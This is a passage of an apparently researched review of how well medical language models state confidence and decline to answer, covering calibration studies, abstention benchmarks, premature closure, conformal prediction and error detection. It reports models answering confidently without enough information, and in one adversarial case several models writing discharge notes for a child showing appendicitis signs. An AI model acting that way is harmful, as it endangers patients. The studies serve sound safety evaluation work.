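*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) tested 12 models from an older generation on 655 licensing exam questions, each worded three ways. The models stated their confidence by dividing 100% among the four answer options. Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time with an average confidence of 76%, while GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with an average confidence of 63%. Averaged over the 12 models, confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones, a difference too small for a doctor to use.

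The paper reports that less accurate models were significantly more confident. That test counts each model once per specialty, as if the results were independent. Across the 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and confidence is about −0.4, which could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that weak models were about as confident as strong ones, so high stated confidence could not be used to tell them apart.

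Newer models have not clearly solved this problem, even on exam questions. In January 2026, *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* reported correlations between confidence and accuracy of −0.09 for ChatGPT-5 and −0.07 for Gemini 2.5. Neither differed significantly from zero, but the p-values imply a sample of about 100 questions, so the study could have missed a modest positive relationship.

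Confidence can also be informative overall but fail on one kind of case. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 vignettes about memory problems caused by either Alzheimer-type disease or depression, with evidence of varying strength. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, saw each vignette in three formats. It was right in 93.5% of the trials that had a correct answer, with an average confidence of 78%, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.88.

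However, when moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type disease came with some signs of depression, accuracy fell to 44%, while confidence fell only to 73%. Doctors might want a second opinion on such patients. This group consisted of only three vignettes, though, and the AUROC is based on seven errors in total.

### Medical images

The worst results come from wrist X-rays. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (Haupt, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) tested three now-old models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. The models were right for 50% to 55% of the children, little better than chance. Gemini gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images, and Claude averaged 79 whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4o mostly gave high numbers with "yes" and low numbers with "no", as if the number were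 the probability of a fracture.

Haupt and colleagues report AUROCs of about 0.5, but these measure how well the answer and its confidence together identify fractures, not how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that cannot detect fractures is guessing, so its confidence could not have separated them. The problem is that its confidence was not about 50, as it should have been. A conventional image classifier trained on such X-rays was right for 82% of the same children, so the X-rays contained usable evidence.

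Three of the models in Boie and colleagues' audit also took the 94 ultrasound cases that Han and colleagues used to compare confidence methods. This makes a rough comparison between exam text and images possible:

| Model | ECE, MedMCQA | ECE, ultrasound | Accuracy, ultrasound | ECE if every score had been 100, ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.063 | 0.176 | 67.0% | 0.330 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.060 | 0.340 | 48.9% | 0.511 |
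| GPT-4o | 0.127 | 0.468 | 43.6% | 0.564 |

The ultrasound figures use the confidence each model stated with its first answer. ECE was about three to six times as high on ultrasound as on MedMCQA. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best-calibrated model on exam questions, was much less well calibrated than GPT-5 on ultrasound, so a hospital could not have predicted the image ranking from the text ranking.

In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) used photographs that patients had taken at home. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to three diagnoses in each of 318 cases, with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. A diagnosis counted as a match if any of three dermatologists had listed it. At a confidence of 5, Gemini's diagnoses matched 67% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's 47%.

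The models gave nearly every first diagnosis about the same rating, averaging 4.1 to 4.2. The correlation between this rating and the dermatologists' confidence in the case was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude. A clinic that referred patients whenever the model gave a low rating would miss many of the cases that dermatologists found difficult. In Boie and colleagues' exam questions, models were best calibrated on dermatology, so good calibration on written questions about rashes may not extend to photographs of them.

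Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the reference standard, since a model could give the correct diagnosis and still not match it. Dermatologists often disagree about these photographs. In a subset of 78 cases, one dermatologist's first diagnosis appeared on either of two colleagues' lists only 58% of the time.

Two models reading electrocardiograms were also almost as confident when wrong as when right, but only one was far too confident overall. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Akar, Kokulu and Sert, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could identify a blocked coronary artery from 36 tracings, repeating each question five times. Gemini's majority answer was right for 56% of the tracings. Its average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong, and its Brier score of 0.40 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got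 by always stating 50% confidence. ChatGPT's majority answer was right for 67%, with an average confidence of 75.1% for right answers and 72.7% for wrong ones. ChatGPT's overall level of confidence was fairly reasonable, but its confidence scores would hardly have helped a doctor decide which tracings to recheck.

### An exception among the image tests

One image study found that a model's stated confidence was very useful even though the model was poorly calibrated. Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro the history and a photograph of each of 200 patients with blistering diseases of the mouth. The models had to choose one of four diseases, divide 100% among the four, and rate their confidence as low (under 50%), moderate (50% to 79%) or high (80% or more).

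| Confidence | Claude Opus 4.7, right answers | Gemini 3 Pro, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 88 of 88 | 120 of 128 |
| Moderate | 92 of 94 | 52 of 72 |
| Low | 4 of 18 | None given |

Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.251, three times Gemini's 0.083, because Claude was underconfident. None of Claude's high-confidence answers was wrong, although Boie and colleagues' interpretation of ECE implies that a quarter of its answers should have been confidently wrong. A doctor who checked only Claude's 18 low-confidence answers would have found 14 of its 16 errors. Using the three confidence categories to separate correct from incorrect answers gives an AUROC of about 0.96 for Claude and 0.71 for Gemini.

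The task was easier than ordinary practice. The clinics supplied sharp, standardised photographs, and every patient had one of the four listed diseases. Claude confused the same two similar diseases in 12 of its 16 errors, so its low confidence ratings may largely reflect that one difficulty. Still, the result shows that stated confidence can track accuracy on images.

*DDx-TRACE* (2026) tests how well models assign probabilities to diagnoses when brain scans have several possible explanations. A model requests scans one at a time and gives four possible diagnoses with probabilities that add up to 1. Its score is the total probability on correct or clinically acceptable diagnoses minus the total on all others. The paper tested 13 models and reports that they can update these probabilities poorly as they receive more scans. The score depends on both knowledge and calibration, so a low score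 does not show which was lacking.

### Explanations written for patients

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested free-text answers instead of fixed options. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered simulated patients' questions about 200 radiology reports and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked all 12,000 answers, and radiologists checked 1,200 of the marks. Of 146 clinically significant errors, 129 (88.4%) had a confidence rating of 8 or more.

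That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because nearly every answer, right or wrong, had a confidence score of 8 or more. The reported rates imply that this was true of about 97% of Claude's answers and at least 99% of GPT-4o mini's. If 9 out of 10 means 90%, average confidence was fairly close to accuracy for Claude and Grok, whose answers were accurate and complete about 94% and 95% of the time. But confidence did little to distinguish better answers from worse ones, as its correlation with quality was at most 0.124 in any model.

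Shin and colleagues conclude that the scores are unreliable for all three models, but their counts suggest that Claude is an exception. Ten of Claude's 26 serious errors had a confidence score below 8, although only about 3% of its answers scored that low. Roughly 7% of these low-confidence answers were serious errors, compared with 0.4% of the others. Checking those answers, about 130 out of 4,000, would have caught ten serious errors and missed 16. All seven of Grok's serious errors had high confidence, so checking its low-confidence answers would not have caught any of them.

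### Whether newer models are better calibrated

When a single study compares models from the same company, the newer model's stated confidence usually matches its accuracy better. GPT-5 had a lower expected calibration error than GPT-4o in all three audits that tested both on medical questions. But Nazzal's exploratory comparison of GPT models found that the confidence of newer or stronger models did not necessarily separate right from wrong answers better. Gemini 3 Pro's first stated confidence barely separated right from wrong answers on ultrasound, and on electrocardiograms it averaged above 90% while the model's accuracy was close to chance.

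The broadest comparison, *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 new, non-medical multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, calculation, exact words in books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, behind the older Gemini 2.5 models.

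Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation, so a release date is a poor guide to calibration, particularly for the small, cheap versions that an app company might choose. GPT-5 scored 0.141 when set to reason briefly, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the highest, so more reasoning seemed to help only up to the standard setting. None of these audits includes the strongest models of late 2026.

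### Why exam results look better

High accuracy is the simplest explanation, because it leaves little room for overconfidence. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, ECE on Boie and colleagues' questions fell by 0.064. The error rate fell by 0.054, so most of this improvement would have appeared even if both models had always reported a confidence of 100. On ultrasound, GPT-5's ECE was 47% lower than if it had always reported 100, a larger reduction than on the exam. By that measure, its confidence was no worse on images, and the cases were harder.

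In Tahermazandarani and colleagues' audit, GPT-5 was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o, but its rate of confident errors was 14.6 points lower, so accuracy cannot fully explain the improvement. To isolate the effect of accuracy, researchers could select exam questions and image cases so that a model gets the same share right in both, for example 70%, and then compare ECE and AUROC. If the two sets no longer differed on these measures, difficulty would be the cause of the original difference.

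A model's stated confidence may also depend on the response format. GPT-4o was underconfident by 11 points in Omar's study, where it divided 100% among the options, and overconfident by about 13 points in Tahermazandarani and colleagues' study, where it gave one number for its chosen answer. The questions also differed, but a reversal that large suggests that the format matters. Byun and colleagues found that rewording the prompt helped little on image questions, except when the prompt asked for the top few answers instead of one.

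Researchers could test this directly by asking the same model the same questions in each format. They could also fit a correction such as Platt scaling on half of the questions and apply it to the other half. If two models then had the same ECE, their original difference in ECE came only from how they used the scale, though any difference in AUROC would remain.

A third possibility is that a model saw the questions and their answers in training, since MedMCQA is public. It would then answer correctly and confidently, and would look well calibrated without having estimated its chance of being right. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well on the private questions in *ConfidenceBench*, which suggests that stated confidence does not depend on memorised items, at least outside medicine. Han and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between 72 older ultrasound cases and 22 published from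 February 2025 onwards, but the newer set was small and they did not compare calibration. Physicians could test for familiarity by writing new questions in the style of MedMCQA, matching them to the old ones for difficulty, and keeping them private. A higher ECE on the new questions would suggest that familiarity had improved calibration on the old ones.

If none of these explains the gap, the cause may be the use of images or free-text answers. To test images, researchers could give a model each rash once as a photograph and once as a dermatologist's written description. If accuracy were lower with the photograph but confidence were the same, the model's confidence would not be reflecting how little information it got from the image. To test free text, they could ask the same question with and without answer options and have physicians mark the open answers.

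## Tests of whether models decline to answer

A stated confidence of 40% helps only if somebody acts on it. A doctor may investigate further, but a patient at home may accept the answer anyway. A model can instead abstain when it is uncertain, by declining to answer, asking for more information or passing the case to a clinician. It should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a deferral.

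Lange, the King's College London researcher, told Managed Healthcare Executive that a thoughtful clinician seeing an unfamiliar kind of patient would say "I need more information before I can say anything useful here." The models he tested did not respond this way. Several benchmarks now measure how often models answer without enough information.

### Removing every right answer

Most abstention tests start with an exam question and delete the right option. Suppose a question describes the patient with scurvy and offers scurvy, leukaemia, nerve damage from alcohol and iron deficiency. Once "scurvy" is gone, every remaining diagnosis is wrong, so the model should decline to choose. Some tests add an option for this, such as "I abstain", and others let the model leave its choice blank. The false-action rate is the share of these questions on which the model picks a diagnosis anyway:

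false-action rate = 1 − abstention rate

A program can convert any multiple-choice exam in this way and mark the results. The substitution test is similar, but its "none of the other answers" option is a valid answer that implies the others are wrong, whereas an abstention option lets a model decline to answer without implying anything about them.

In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models on MetaMedQA, a version of MedQA that includes questions without a right answer. The models did well on ordinary questions but often failed to identify questions that they lacked the knowledge to answer or that had no right answer.

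Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, removed the right answers from standard medical question sets and added an "I abstain" option. Their benchmark, MedQAbstain, treats abstaining as a safety decision with clinical consequences. Models rarely abstained, even when the question was hidden. A lack of medical knowledge cannot explain their failure to abstain in that case, because noticing that a question is missing requires no medical training.

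Tahermazandarani and colleagues also recorded confidence. In the 500 MedMCQA questions from their calibration audit, they replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", then counted confident errors (those made with about 80% confidence or more) as before.

| Model | Abstained | Chose a wrong answer | Confident errors, share of all questions | Average confidence |
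|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 42.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 63.2% | 42.4% | 87.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.2% | 76.0% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.8% | 18.6% | 69.1% |

The table omits Llama-3-8B because the paper reports more confident errors for it (82.8%) than errors (79.8%).

GPT-5 abstained least of these four models but made the fewest confident errors. It was slightly underconfident on the intact questions, and its confidence fell by about 12 points when the right answer was missing, while GPT-4o's fell by less than 5. A doctor who ignored every answer below 80% confidence would therefore have been misled less than half as often by GPT-5 as by GPT-4o. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis of MetaMedQA with two GPT models, argues that abstaining, noticing a missing answer and having informative confidence are separate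 abilities. GPT-5's results fit that view.

GPT-5's low abstention rate may partly reflect the wording of the abstention option, "insufficient information". Tahermazandarani and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of missing clinical information, but they removed only the correct answer from the list and left the case complete. If a model identified scurvy and detected that it was not listed, "insufficient information" would have been false.

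### The wording of the abstention option

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wording directly. They tested 17 models on questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the *JAMA* Clinical Challenges, which describe complicated real cases and ask what to do next. They replaced the right answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance".

On the *JAMA* cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%. The cases and wrong options were the same for each wording, so a study that used only one wording could have reported a false-action rate from 50% to 80%. On average, the models also chose "None of the above" most often and "I need assistance" least often on all three question sets.

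This order is partly reasonable, because a model that knows the listed treatments are wrong can truthfully answer "None of the above" but not "I don't know." However, even when the only alternative was a single wrong answer, the models chose "I need assistance" 36% of the time on average, less than the 50% expected from random choice.

Guo and colleagues then offered "None of the above" and "I don't know" together, and told the models to choose the first if they could rule out every answer and the second if they were unsure. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases and GPT-4o in fewer than 3%. Across the 17 models, the average was 5% to 9%, depending on the question set, while wrong answers made up 52% to 71% of choices.

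The paper also reports that merely adding "I don't know" can increase wrong answers. For GPT-5.2, the effect was small and inconsistent. Without written reasoning, its wrong answers fell by 2 points on MedQA and rose by 3 on the *JAMA* cases. With reasoning, they rose by 7 points on MedQA and fell by 6 on the *JAMA* cases. Guo and colleagues gave the OpenAI models only 400 questions from each set, so some of these shifts could be due to chance.

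They also conclude that larger models have a bigger "humility deficit", defined as accuracy on the original questions minus the abstention rate on the altered ones. This measure penalises models for answering the original questions correctly. A model that guesses at random among four options scores about 25% on both and has no deficit. A model with 90% accuracy and 50% abstention is better at both tasks but has a deficit of 40 points. On the *JAMA* cases, the newer GPT-5.2 abstained more often than GPT-4o (50% against 30%).

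### Removing facts from the case

In a clinic, the missing item is usually a fact about the patient. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested for this with MedAbstain, which presents each question in four versions:

| | No abstention option | Abstention option |
|---|---|---|
| Complete case | Original question | Tests whether the option alone changes behaviour |
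| Key details removed | Tests the effect of missing facts | Tests whether the model abstains when facts are missing |

Machcha and colleagues took questions from MedQA and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. They used GPT-4.1-mini to identify and remove the details needed for the answer. They measured uncertainty by the size of the answer sets that conformal prediction produced, since a less certain model needs a larger set to have a high chance of including the right answer.

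Adding an abstention option raised uncertainty much more than removing key details did. Models abstained most often when the researchers did both. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

Machcha and colleagues conclude from this that developers should offer models an explicit way to abstain. That seems sensible, but the comparison is uneven because adding an option can enlarge the answer set even if the model is no more uncertain. The question may also remain answerable after a detail is removed, since exam cases usually contain several clues. Without the gastric bypass, the patient's diet, bleeding gums and lost teeth would still suggest scurvy. The test would be stronger if doctors confirmed that each shortened case no longer supports an answer.

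### Premature closure in five models

Doctors use the term "premature closure" for settling on a diagnosis or plan before they have enough information. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested for it using both exam questions and free-text conversations, which allows a comparison between formats that is not possible with the multiple-choice benchmarks. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 3 between November 2025 and April 2026.

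The exam part used 500 questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA, written at medical schools across Africa. Handler and colleagues removed the correct option from half the questions in each set and mixed the two halves, so a model could not succeed by always abstaining. They prompted the model to respond as a careful clinician and choose the best option or none.

The conversations came from HealthBench. Physicians had tagged 181 as lacking context but low-risk and 180 as lacking context and possibly urgent. Another 250 called for an answer that expressed some uncertainty, and the last 250 contained enough information for a direct answer. A further 191 messages in which physicians had tried to elicit unsafe answers came from *HealthBench Professional*.

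The table gives the rate of premature closure with an ordinary prompt, then with a safety prompt:

| Model | MedQA, right option removed | AfriMed-QA, right option removed | Adversarial messages | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81%, 65% | 82%, 66% | 59%, 51% | 25%, 19% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78%, 53% | 74%, 48% | 91%, 82% | 45%, 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55%, 48% | 53%, 45% | 77%, 62% | 34%, 28% |
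| GPT-5.4 | 64%, 42% | 68%, 47% | 74%, 54% | 21%, 16% |
| Grok 3 | 75%, 29% | 73%, 34% | 90%, 76% | 24%, 16% |

With the ordinary prompt, the models answered 55% to 81% of the altered MedQA questions. They responded inappropriately to an average of 30% of the HealthBench conversations and 78% of the adversarial messages.

The 30% average failure rate understates the problem because 250 of the 861 conversations were controls, on which a direct answer never counted as a failure. Excluding them raises the average to about 42%. More than half of the failures came from the 181 low-risk conversations that lacked context. The models answered these without seeking clarification 81% of the time on average, while they failed on 19% of the possibly urgent ones. They apparently respond to signs of danger much better than to missing information.

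In one low-risk conversation, a patient mentioned recurrent hand tremors and little else. Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail and gave interim advice before recommending a follow-up visit. Some patients would find this response useful, but it met few of the criteria physicians had written for the conversation and scored 0.08. With the safety prompt, Grok 3 mentioned possible causes briefly, recommended an evaluation and explained when to seek emergency care, which raised the score to 0.75.

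One adversarial message described a five-year-old with fever and the classic signs of appendicitis, then asked for notes to discharge the child with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude wrote the notes with either prompt, without questioning the plan. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 warned of the risk but still complied, and only Gemini refused.

Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the altered exam questions and best on the adversarial messages. The other four models ranked in nearly the same order on both tests, so the tests probably measure something in common. Still, a hospital that chose a model by its exam abstention rate would have rejected the one that best resisted unsafe requests. The comparison on adversarial messages may be slightly unfair to GPT-5.4, since that benchmark is skewed toward examples that were hard for OpenAI's own models.

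In the conversation tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each judged every response, including their own, and the published rates use GPT-5.4's verdicts. The two judges agreed fairly well (κ = 0.685, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they could both miss problems that clinicians would notice.

### What a safety prompt changes

For the exam questions, the safety prompt instructed models to abstain unless they were highly confident that an option was clearly correct. It also included the sentence "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess", which is untrue when a delay is dangerous. With this prompt, the average false-action rate fell from 71% to 47% on MedQA and from 70% to 48% on AfriMed-QA.

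Accuracy on the intact questions fell by only 1.0 point on average for four of the models. Grok 3's accuracy fell considerably more, so its large drop in false actions came partly from abstaining more often in general.

Whether the prompt is worth using depends on how often questions have no right option. For the four models other than Grok 3, the prompt lowered the false-action rate by about 18 points. If 100 of 1,000 questions had no right option, it would prevent about 18 wrong answers but also about 9 right ones. The two numbers would be equal if about 5% of the questions had no right option. Since a wrong answer usually does more harm than an abstention, the prompt would probably be worth using below that share too.

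In the conversations, the safety prompt told models to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent and to state their uncertainty when they lacked information. It lowered premature closure by 4 to 8 points on HealthBench and by 9 to 20 points on the adversarial messages, but every model still failed on more than half of the adversarial messages. On the 250 controls, the models asked for clarification or referred the patient elsewhere in 3.5% of cases with either prompt, so the safety prompt did not make them needlessly cautious.

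Training could change this behaviour more than prompting does. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to decline unanswerable questions and then explain why they can't be answered. The explanation could help a doctor decide what to do next. If it says that the patient's kidney function is missing, for example, the doctor knows which test to order.

### Deciding, asking and deferring

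An abstention rate combines two decisions with different consequences for a patient. When the record lacks a fact, the model should ask for it, but when the case is beyond the model's ability, more facts may not help and a clinician should take over. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) gave models asking and deferring as separate choices.

One test used 50 synthetic cases from DDXPlus, a collection of artificial patients with known diagnoses. Models saw each case with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its evidence but were not told how much was hidden. In each of the resulting 200 situations, a model could name a diagnosis from a fixed list, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. If it asked for more information, it picked one question from a list of those remaining about that patient. After receiving the answer, it had to name a diagnosis or defer.

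Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Gemini named a diagnosis in 92% of cases when given 75% of the evidence. Qwen requested more evidence in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence, and in 50% when it had all of it. GPT deferred more often than Gemini. Some of these differences may come from the setup, because GPT ran with its reasoning switched off while the other two used their default settings.

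Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen asked useful questions. In 105 situations, they compared the result of answering the question it picked with the result of revealing a random item from the same list:

| After one more item | Item Qwen picked | Random item |
|---|---|---|
| Named a diagnosis | 71 | 60 |
| Right diagnosis | 46 | 40 |
| Share of diagnoses that were right | 64.8% | 66.7% |

The items that Qwen picked seemed to make it more likely to give a diagnosis, but not reliably more accurate. Of the 11 additional diagnoses, six were right and five were wrong. Even the increase in diagnoses is uncertain, since it was just inside the usual threshold for significance on one statistical test and just outside on another (p = 0.052). The experiment also doesn't show the effect of an extra item compared with none, because Qwen received one in both conditions.

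Finally, Yang and Wu compared the three choices with a simpler version in which Qwen could only decide or abstain. Being able to ask made it less productive and hardly any safer:

| Out of 200 situations | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

Part of the loss came from Qwen's tendency to ask for more information when none was left, which ended the case without a diagnosis. In a real clinic, a doctor could nearly always find out more, so the same tendency might waste time instead. The study recorded which actions the models chose, but nobody labelled the best action in each situation, so it couldn't measure how often they chose well.

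### Whether exam instructions explain the failures

Students can normally assume that one option on an exam question is right, so they might pick the closest one when the expected answer is missing. A model trained on many such exams might do the same, even if it would not be careless with patients. If so, false-action rates on altered exam questions overstate how often models would answer inappropriately in a clinic.

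Several results support this objection. Rewording the abstention option changed GPT-5.2's rate by 30 points, and adding one instruction lowered the average in Handler and colleagues' study by more than 20 points. A fixed tendency to answer would not depend so much on the wording of the task.

Some of the "wrong" choices may also have been defensible. Handler and colleagues used a program to delete the correct options, and in Bedi and colleagues' study a clinician rejected 32 of 100 similar questions. Even if 32% of Handler and colleagues' questions still had a defensible option and the models always chose it, the models would have answered about 57% of the remaining questions, so faulty questions cannot explain most of the failures.

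The conversations test the objection better because they have no list of options. Their failure rate was about 42% without the controls, compared with about 70% on the altered exams. The questions differ, but the gap suggests that the exam format inflates the rates. The problem persists without that format, especially when a patient's message is vague and sounds harmless.

Even the conversations put some pressure on the models to answer, because the ordinary prompt asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response". The safety prompt added the advice about uncertainty but kept that request, so no condition tested the models without the request. MedQAbstain provides evidence against such pressure as the explanation, because its models rarely abstained even though it described the choice as a matter of patient safety.

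The objection is therefore partly right. A 70% false-action rate on an altered exam should not be taken as an estimate of the rate in a clinic, but the failures on vague messages are serious on their own. To measure how much the format matters, researchers could present the same incomplete cases as exam questions and as patients' messages, with identical instructions about abstaining, and have doctors answer them too.

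### Conformal prediction

A hospital does not have to rely on a model to hold back. Software can take the model's probabilities and decide which answers to pass on, as conformal prediction does when it builds its answer sets. With an error target of 10%, it works as follows:

1. The hospital collects 99 cases with known diagnoses, called the calibration set, and the model assigns a probability to every option in each case.
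2. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability of the right option. If the model gave the true diagnosis a probability of 0.70, the score is 0.30. High scores mean that the model found the truth surprising.
3. The software sorts the scores and takes the one at position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90, counting from the smallest. Suppose this score is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, the software keeps every option whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

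If the model gives a new patient probabilities of 0.70 for pulmonary embolism, 0.18 for pneumonia, 0.08 for pericarditis and 0.04 for a torn aorta, the set contains pulmonary embolism and pneumonia.

The method guarantees that:

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 0.90

The proof assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the 99 earlier ones, meaning that every order of the 100 patients is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the right option stays in the set. The argument does not require the model to be accurate or calibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets.

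The guarantee is an average over patients. If the answer sets contain the right answer for 95% of 900 patients with common diseases and 45% of 100 patients with rare ones, the overall rate is exactly 90%. Testoni and Calixto found a milder imbalance of this kind in infectious disease questions. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. A hospital that calibrates on only 99 cases can, by chance, end up with a true rate of about 85% for as long as it keeps that cut-off.

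Distribution shift violates the assumption behind the proof. If the hospital opened a clinic for rare diseases and kept the old cut-off, the sets in that clinic would contain the right answer only 45% of the time. The software would give no warning, because it does not receive the true diagnoses of new patients. Recalibrating on cases from the new clinic would restore the guarantee but make the sets larger.

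Conformal prediction also assumes that the right answer is among the options. When it isn't, as in the altered exam questions, no prediction set can contain it.

### Limiting errors among the answers given

A hospital might let the model answer whenever its set contains one option, and send every other case to a doctor. The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases and does not cover those single answers separately. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 sets contain one option and the other 500 contain every option. The full sets always include the correct answer, so all 100 errors that the guarantee permits could fall among the single answers, and 20% of them would be wrong.

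Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, propose a method that directly limits the error rate among answered cases. It works with any uncertainty score, such as semantic entropy. For a given threshold, the method counts the errors among the calibration cases the model would have answered and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It then chooses the most permissive threshold for which this upper bound stays below the target. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target cannot be met.

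They compare two ways to calculate the bound. With n answered cases and a permitted chance γ that the bound is too low, the Hoeffding bound is:

upper bound = errors / n + √(ln(1/γ) / (2n))

The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact binomial distribution, which makes it tighter than the Hoeffding bound when errors are rare. Suppose the model answers 200 calibration cases and gets 4 wrong, an observed error rate of 2%. With γ = 0.05, the Hoeffding bound is about 10.7% and the Clopper–Pearson bound is about 4.5%. If the target were 5%, the hospital could use this threshold under the Clopper–Pearson bound but not under the Hoeffding bound.

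The experiments used general questions and small open models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-14B got 16.8% of all questions wrong. With a target error rate of 5%, the Clopper–Pearson version answered 66% of the questions and got 4.4% of those wrong. The Hoeffding version answered 45% and got 2.3% of those wrong. It found no acceptable threshold in 19 of 100 random splits of the data. Vicuna-7B, which got 41% of all questions wrong, never qualified for the 5% target.

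The two kinds of guarantee suit different tasks:

| | Conformal prediction | Bound on answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A set of possible answers | One answer or an abstention |
| What it limits | How often the set misses the right answer, over all cases | How often an answer is wrong, among cases answered |
| Response to a weak model | Larger sets | More abstentions, or no usable threshold |
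| Main assumption | New cases are exchangeable with calibration cases | The same |

A set of possible answers would suit a doctor working through a differential diagnosis. A limit on wrong answers suits a system that replies to patients unsupervised, because each patient sees only one answer.

Trying many thresholds also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Dong and Shinnou's theorem accounts for this by dividing the permitted chance of failure among all the thresholds. In their experiments, they skipped the division and tried every score in the calibration set as a threshold. In a few splits where a weak Vicuna model barely qualified for the 5% target, 5.5% or 5.7% of its answers were wrong.

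Stricter error limits require more calibration data. To certify an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, a hospital needs at least 299 answered calibration cases without a single error, even if it tests only one threshold. It would need at least as many for each patient group that had to meet the limit separately. The guarantee also assumes that the model stays the same, so the hospital would have to repeat the calibration whenever the provider updated the model.

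## Experiments in detecting errors in clinical text

When a model answers a question it should have declined, someone has to find the error afterwards, and doctors' own notes need checking too. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) cites a US survey in which one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported a mistake in it, and 40% considered the mistake serious. A program that checks finished text can be used whether a doctor or a model wrote it, and unlike semantic entropy, it does not need repeated answers from the model that produced the text.

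### Planted errors in clinical notes

MEDEC is a collection of 3,848 short clinical texts, each either correct or containing exactly one error. Annotators made most of them from MedQA questions, writing the right answer into one version of the patient's story and a wrong answer into another. In one text, a young man collapses while pitching in a baseball game, and the stated cause is a narrowed heart valve, although the findings indicate a thickened heart muscle. The other 488 texts are real notes from University of Washington hospitals. Medical students planted errors in half of these, usually by replacing a term with a similar one, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

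Models had to decide whether a text contained an error, find the sentence containing it and correct it. Two doctors did the same for 569 of the 925 test texts.

| | Texts classified correctly | Error sentence identified | Correction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% | 0.45 |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 65.6% | 0.28 |
| o1-mini | 69.1% | 59.7% | 0.62 |
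| o1-preview | 67.5% | 61.4% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.1% | 35.4% | 0.39 |

About 51% of the test texts contained an error, so a program that flagged everything would have classified about 51% correctly. Both doctors did better than every model, but Doctor 2's lead over Claude was only 1.4 points, and the doctors did not read all the texts the models were tested on.

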